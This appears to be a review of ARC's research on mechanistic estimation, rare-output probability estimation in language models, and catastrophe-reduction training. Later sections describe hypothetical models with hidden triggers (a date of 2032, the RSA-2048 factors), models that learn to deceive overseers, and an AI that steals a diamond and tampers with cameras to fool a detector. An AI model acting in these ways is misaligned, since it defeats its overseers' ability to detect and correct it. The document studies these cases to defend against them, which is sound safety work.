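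Combining the formula with sampling added little in Phase 2. 504aldo calculated that a control variate would have had to reduce sampling's variance by a factor of at least 33 to justify the computation it required, but the best available one reduced it by a factor of 1.5.

The change between the phases fits ARC's conjecture that the relative error of cumulant propagation is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, for L layers of n neurons. L/n fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, so with K = 3 the bound falls by a factor of 8³ = 512. The participants' own figures for K = 3 imply that the squared error fell from about 120 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.45 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of roughly 270. The outputs also varied about twice as much in Phase 2, so the relative error fell by a factor of about 500. Different people wrote the two programs, so the close match is partly luck.

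The matching sampling principle is that a good enough mechanistic estimate exists, even if nobody has found it, so none of this refutes it. ARC's proofs also assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows. But hundreds of entrants in Phase 1 had help from strong AI systems and a cash incentive, and the published formulas still did worse than random sampling.

### Does deduction always beat sampling?

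Under the matching sampling principle, a mechanistic estimate only has to do as well as sampling. For about six months, ARC worked on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimate always does strictly better. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this conjecture is false.

The idea behind cumulative squared error is to add up an estimator's mean squared error over all budgets: the error with the compute of one run, of two runs, of three, and so on. For random sampling the total is

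variance × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

This sum grows without limit, but slowly, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 terms and 14.4 after a million. For an estimator's total to be finite, its error must fall slightly faster than 1/N. An error of 1/(N × (ln N)²) would be small enough, but 1/(N × ln N) would not. ARC describes the improvement as a logarithmic speedup.

ARC found mechanistic estimates with a finite total for several problems:

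- the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, using the one-factor-at-a-time method
- the result of multiplying and summing random tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions
- the covariance of the output when several linear operations follow one another, even if someone chooses the operations to be as difficult as possible

Such a small speedup would hardly matter in practice. ARC wanted it because "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, whereas having a finite total is a precise property. If a mechanistic estimate with this property always existed, AI systems could search for estimators that have it, and some of those might be mechanistic. The property was an imperfect substitute, since quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples evenly, often have it too.

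An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, just as ARC was about to release its paper on the conjecture. ARC checked the proof in Lean. According to a summary by GPT-6 Astra, the counterexample is a process that starts in one of B states and follows random maps through B layers. The output depends on which half of the states it ends in. Following the maps layer by layer takes B steps, but a program can store some paths in advance. A new path soon meets a stored one, and the program can then skip to the end of the stored path. Each sample then takes much less computation, which makes sampling harder to beat.

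The counterexample refutes the stronger conjecture but not the matching sampling principle, because a mechanistic estimate might still equal sampling on a problem where nothing can strictly beat it. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture in which the measure of work is the number of values an algorithm looks up in a random table. ARC thinks the main version, which counts ordinary computation, is very likely false too, but a full disproof may need an unproven assumption that some computations are hard.

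Hilton and colleagues regard the result as a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. It makes them less hopeful of finding a simple formal substitute for the matching sampling principle, but only slightly less confident in the principle itself. They spent about a person-year on the work and now consider that a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

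## Can weight-based estimates be extended to trained networks?

Weight-based estimates have been extended to trained networks only in very limited cases. ARC has estimated by hand the accuracy of trained networks with 10 and 32 parameters, but cumulant propagation, its method for larger networks, relies on the weights being random. ARC explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants that the method drops much more important.

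Suppose three neurons, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and any two of them are independent. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 when all three are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its average output depends on how the three are related:

| Relationship | Average output |
|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1/8 |
| x₃ always equals x₁ × x₂ | 1/4 |
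| x₃ always equals −x₁ × x₂ | 0 |

Every mean and covariance is 0 in all three cases, so a method that tracks only means and covariances and treats the sum as Gaussian gives the same estimate, about 0.11, for each. Only the joint third-order cumulant, which is 0, 1 and −1 respectively, distinguishes the cases.

Such relationships have little effect in a wide random network. With 256 neurons per layer, a typical weight is about 0.09. A three-way relationship affects the next layer in proportion to the product of three weights, about 0.0007, and the effects of different groups mostly cancel because their signs are random. But training can put large weights on the neurons whose combination is useful. Tracking every group of three neurons would require about 2.8 million cumulants per layer and would still miss a relationship that only appears among ten neurons.

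### Building the advice during training

As a remedy, ARC proposes giving the estimator advice about which higher-order correlations to track. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining algorithm builds up this advice alongside the weights. The estimator has the same limits on compute and error as before, but the error is now averaged over random training runs as well as random contexts. The estimator therefore has to be accurate for typical training runs, but it can fail on a few unlucky ones.

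It may be impossible to explain a network by studying only its finished weights, though this would be simpler than following it through training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from the code except what the program outputs for each input. If a network's weights hid its algorithm this well, studying them would be no better than running the network. ARC's 2026 overview proposes to avoid this problem by recording new structure as training adds it, much as someone who watched a programmer write the original code would still understand the program after it was scrambled.

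This only works for someone who has followed the model's training from the start. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations*, Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, considers the case where a company gives further training to a base model it built years earlier. Matolcsi thinks ARC would see this as possibly fatal to its plans, and might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

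The estimator also has to use the advice without checking it. ARC considered a version that allows checking, but this would multiply the allowed compute by the number of parameters, which is 432 for the network in ARC's open challenge and a trillion for a very large language model.

### A network with one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at handling a trained network uses an MLP with one very wide hidden layer and a single output. Training adjusts only the output weights, and the weights into the hidden layer stay random. If f(x) is the output before the final activation function, then knowing the cumulants of f is enough to compute the average output.

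Cumulant propagation could fail here because the trained weights might make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and calculates the cumulants from its coefficients. With one standard Gaussian input, for example, f might be

f(x) = x + a(x² − 1)

Its mean is 0, its variance is 1 + 2a² and its third cumulant is 6a + 8a³. For a = ½, the variance is 1.5 and the third cumulant is 4. In the third cumulant, the 6a term uses the coefficient of x twice and a once, while the 8a³ term uses a three times.

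With more inputs, the coefficients form tables. For 10 inputs, the degree-three table has 1,000 entries. ARC plans to supply these tables as advice, and it believes an algorithm could learn them in parallel with training. The advice can hold the tables as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator is compared against.

The hard part is adding up infinitely many terms. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, brute force is fast enough. Otherwise the algorithm needs to recognise negligible terms and skip them. ARC reported substantial partial progress on this in November 2025 but has not announced a solution in its later posts. A solution would still not cover deeper networks, hidden layers of ordinary width, or networks in which training changes every layer.

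### Advice as a compressed description

For networks in general, ARC's leading idea is that advice should be a shorter description of the weights. For example, if a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and the weight from input j to neuron i is uᵢ × vⱼ, then 2,000 numbers determine all one million weights. Every neuron receives the same weighted sum of the inputs, multiplied by its own uᵢ.

An estimator that treated these weights as random would be very inaccurate. The next layer adds up 1,000 activations that all depend on a single number, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply and the total need not be close to Gaussian, however wide the layer is. The compressed description reduces the problem to an average over one Gaussian number, which is easy to compute.

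ARC outlines a general strategy along these lines:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every network whose weights have no shorter description that quickly rebuilds them.
2. For any other network, supply the shorter description as advice.
3. Check that it rebuilds the weights, and apply the estimator to the description instead.

ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the weights compressible. It is unsure whether an explaining algorithm could find the compressed description as fast as training finds the weights.

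ARC has since said that the strategy probably doesn't work as stated. Its counterexample uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A network might first apply such a function to its own weights and then use the result to compute its output. The weights could look random even though the result was highly structured, so the advice would have to compress the result instead of the weights.

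The shortest description of a network can also be useless in practice. The rules of a few board games, a training algorithm and a random seed are enough to specify AlphaZero, which learned to play without human examples. But getting the network from this description requires repeating the whole training run. ARC's 2026 overview suggests, as a half-formed idea, that the right advice might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

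### Rare outputs in language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested some simpler methods related to these on trained transformer language models with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random token sequences from one of eight sources, including Python code, Spanish text and hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a particular token would score highest as the next token.

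The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per source. The methods they compared were limited to roughly the compute of 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target only when two particular tokens appear at the end of the input, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the event has a probability of one in a million. If we instead draw each of these tokens half the time, the event happens in a quarter of the runs. Each token is now 500 times too common, so we weight each success by 1/500², or 0.000004. The average over all runs is then ¼ × 0.000004, which equals the original probability of one in a million.

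In practice nobody knows in advance which tokens to favour. One of Wu and Hilton's methods used gradients to score every possible token at each position separately. Another changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that work together. The random walk did worse than separate scoring on the smaller models but better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

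Activation extrapolation doesn't look for inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), collects the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. Take four activations with parts

(2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0), (0, −2)

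and suppose the model outputs the target when the parts add up to at least 3. None of the four does so. But there are 16 ways to recombine them, and one of these, 2 + 2, passes the threshold, so QLD estimates a probability of 1/16. With 65,536 activations, it gets about 4.3 billion combinations.

Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which beat a simple Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit was barely better than always giving the best constant guess, which Wu and Hilton used as a stand-in for ordinary sampling. Matolcsi points out that this is a negative result for ARC, because the method based on its ideas did worse than the established alternative. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the event. If a model output the SHA-256 hash of its input (a standard cryptographic scrambling), finding an input that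 gave one particular hash would be hopeless, but estimating that hash's probability would be easy because one can treat the output as random.

### A ranking that depends on the score

Wu and Hilton's score for an estimate q of a true probability p was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero would score infinity. Importance sampling often gave zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

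Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true probabilities in a real application. They designed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much worse underestimates are than overestimates. They also tried a new method that estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of activations pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million.

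Under a score that treated both kinds of error about equally, the new method beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. The four activations above show how QLD can overestimate. Their parts are uncorrelated, but a 2 in one part always comes with a 0 in the other, so if the model produces only these four activations, the true probability is zero, not 1/16.

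Estimates for the rarest events are also hard to score. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" value measured from those runs is itself uncertain by almost half. Another limitation is that the new method explores activations that may not correspond to any possible text.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether ARC's programme can work on trained networks, because none of their methods deduces its estimate from the weights. QLD uses ARC's presumption of independence but applies it to sampled activations. Other recent work studies more realistic behaviour but also depends on sampling. Parulekar and Liu report that Jones and colleagues used extreme-value statistics to forecast from small tests how often rare failures will occur at deployment scale, and that Angell and colleagues used importance sampling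 to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question.

### Training down the chance of a catastrophe

ARC wants to use these estimates to train catastrophic behaviour out of AI systems. The plan starts with a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that investigates each output at length. Such a detector might be too slow to use on every output after release. During training, one process would search for input distributions on which the estimated chance of a catastrophe is high, and another would adjust the model to lower that chance.

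With importance sampling, this is close to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them. Wu and Hilton hope other kinds of estimate would work even when nobody can find such an input. Hilton's talk, *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Matolcsi discusses a harder case from Christiano in a post also titled *Low probability estimation*. A model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any input distribution that developers can construct gives the correct factors a vanishingly small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behavior would be too small to influence training.

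ARC acknowledges the problem and wants to allow distributions that nobody can sample from, such as one whose samples always include the correct factors. This distribution is easy to describe, but sampling from it would require solving the factoring problem. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out method for estimating probabilities on such distributions.

Matolcsi doubts that the estimates are possible even in apparently simple cases. One example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. This could happen in countless unlikely ways, and Matolcsi can't see how any method could add up their probabilities. ARC usually answered that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, but Matolcsi still didn't understand what this meant after a year at ARC.

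### Facts that are not in the weights

Real inputs raise a further difficulty, because people know their distribution only from examples. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that all three occur together is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. The model's weights might not be enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

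ARC allows its methods to learn such facts from samples because it thinks the model needs a mechanistic explanation but the data doesn't. It argues that training optimises a model to look good to people, which may lead the model to deceive them, whereas nobody has optimised the world in this way, except when data is deliberately poisoned.

Combining the two can work better than sampling alone. Suppose an input is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and a network gives a dangerous output whenever the input exceeds 3. If the mean is 0, a dangerous output has probability 0.00135, and 100 samples will include none about 87% of the time. But the same samples typically estimate the mean to within 0.1, and a mean between −0.1 and 0.1 puts the probability between 0.00097 and 0.00187. This depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian, and nobody has a comparably simple formula for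 the distribution of prompts people send to a chatbot.

Matolcsi worries most about where to stop explaining. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appeared together in its training data. No analysis of the weights can explain why they did, so an explanation has to accept this pattern as a given. But if an explanation also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, it is useless for safety. Trying to explain too much is also a problem. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and an explaining algorithm could waste all its compute working out the law of gravity that connects them.

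In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC said its position had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For instance, it should be possible to deduce how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent. An explanation may assume only facts about the outside world, and should use the simplest ones that suffice. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

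The reply also drops the attempt to decide which details deserve an explanation. A single body of advice, about as large as the network, would describe the network's structure, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by using more compute. This makes the programme much clearer and easier to test, because a failure on a purely computational task can no longer be blamed on the data. But it also makes the task more ambitious, as the reply acknowledges.

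### The right output for the wrong reason

A capable model might also fool the catastrophe detector. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the reason a model normally gets good results and checking whether that reason still applies to each new input. In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Cameras normally show the diamond because it is there. If the system steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras, they still show a diamond, but because of the tampering.

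But harmless events can also be new. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) imagines a robber who attacks with tiny robots unlike anything in the training examples, and a guard that saves the diamond by building its own tiny robots. It is unclear whether the diamond has stayed in the vault for the usual reason, and a detector that flagged this case might raise false alarms constantly.

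ARC's answer relies on tampering being fragile. Deleting half of a tampering guard's actions might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, whereas deleting half of an honest guard's actions might let the robber take the diamond but would leave the cameras in agreement. The test fails, however, if the robber also attacks the cameras. Deleting half of an honest guard's actions could then leave some cameras unprotected, and the pictures would conflict even though the guard hadn't tampered with anything. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no solution to this.

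Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture, according to ARC's 2026 overview, and ARC has mostly set it aside. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some distinguished normal from anomalous behaviour well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tested.

### One theory or many?

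ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. Matolcsi gives the full programme almost no chance of success, and recalls that others at ARC usually put the chance at 10% to 20%. Matolcsi considers the missing algorithms a bigger problem than any single theoretical obstacle, but says it would be surprising and very impressive if one method explained several different networks on several different algorithmic tasks.

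A milder criticism is that ARC's ideas are useful but may not be the right basis for a whole theory of explanation. Independence assumptions are a good way to specify which parts of a network can be treated as noise, but they may not be the best way to describe everything else it does. Trained networks may share regularities, such as approximate symmetries, that make them much easier to explain than arbitrary programs, and a theory built to cover the worst case could miss these. On this view, researchers should test particular assumptions on increasingly realistic networks and develop the general theory from the results. For example, they might ask which independence assumption captures the way an image model handles the random texture of a cat's fur.

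ARC's work on *AlgZoo* already takes some steps in this direction. In an earlier reply to Matolcsi, an ARC researcher defended a more modest goal, a formal framework for these arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. The researcher expected this to be useful even if the specific safety plans changed, for the same reason that completely reverse-engineering a network would be. After further discussion, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic safety application would also have to deal with facts about the world.

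### Explanations that no one can read

Even if all this worked, people might not be able to understand the resulting explanation. Matolcsi used to describe the job at ARC as basically mechanistic interpretability, done in a more principled way that might be easier to automate. That description is fair if interpretability means deriving a network's behaviour from its structure, but poor if the goal is for people to understand the network.

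Someone reading an explanation might notice a danger that nobody had thought to define, whereas people can use an estimator only to answer specific questions. ARC hopes the same advice will serve for many different questions, which would reduce this disadvantage, but someone would still have to think of each question and state it formally.

People could check an unreadable explanation by comparing its estimates with samples, as ARC does for random networks. This works for common events and, with billions of runs, for fairly rare ones. If an event is too rare to appear in any test, they would have to trust the estimator because it had been right about events they could check.
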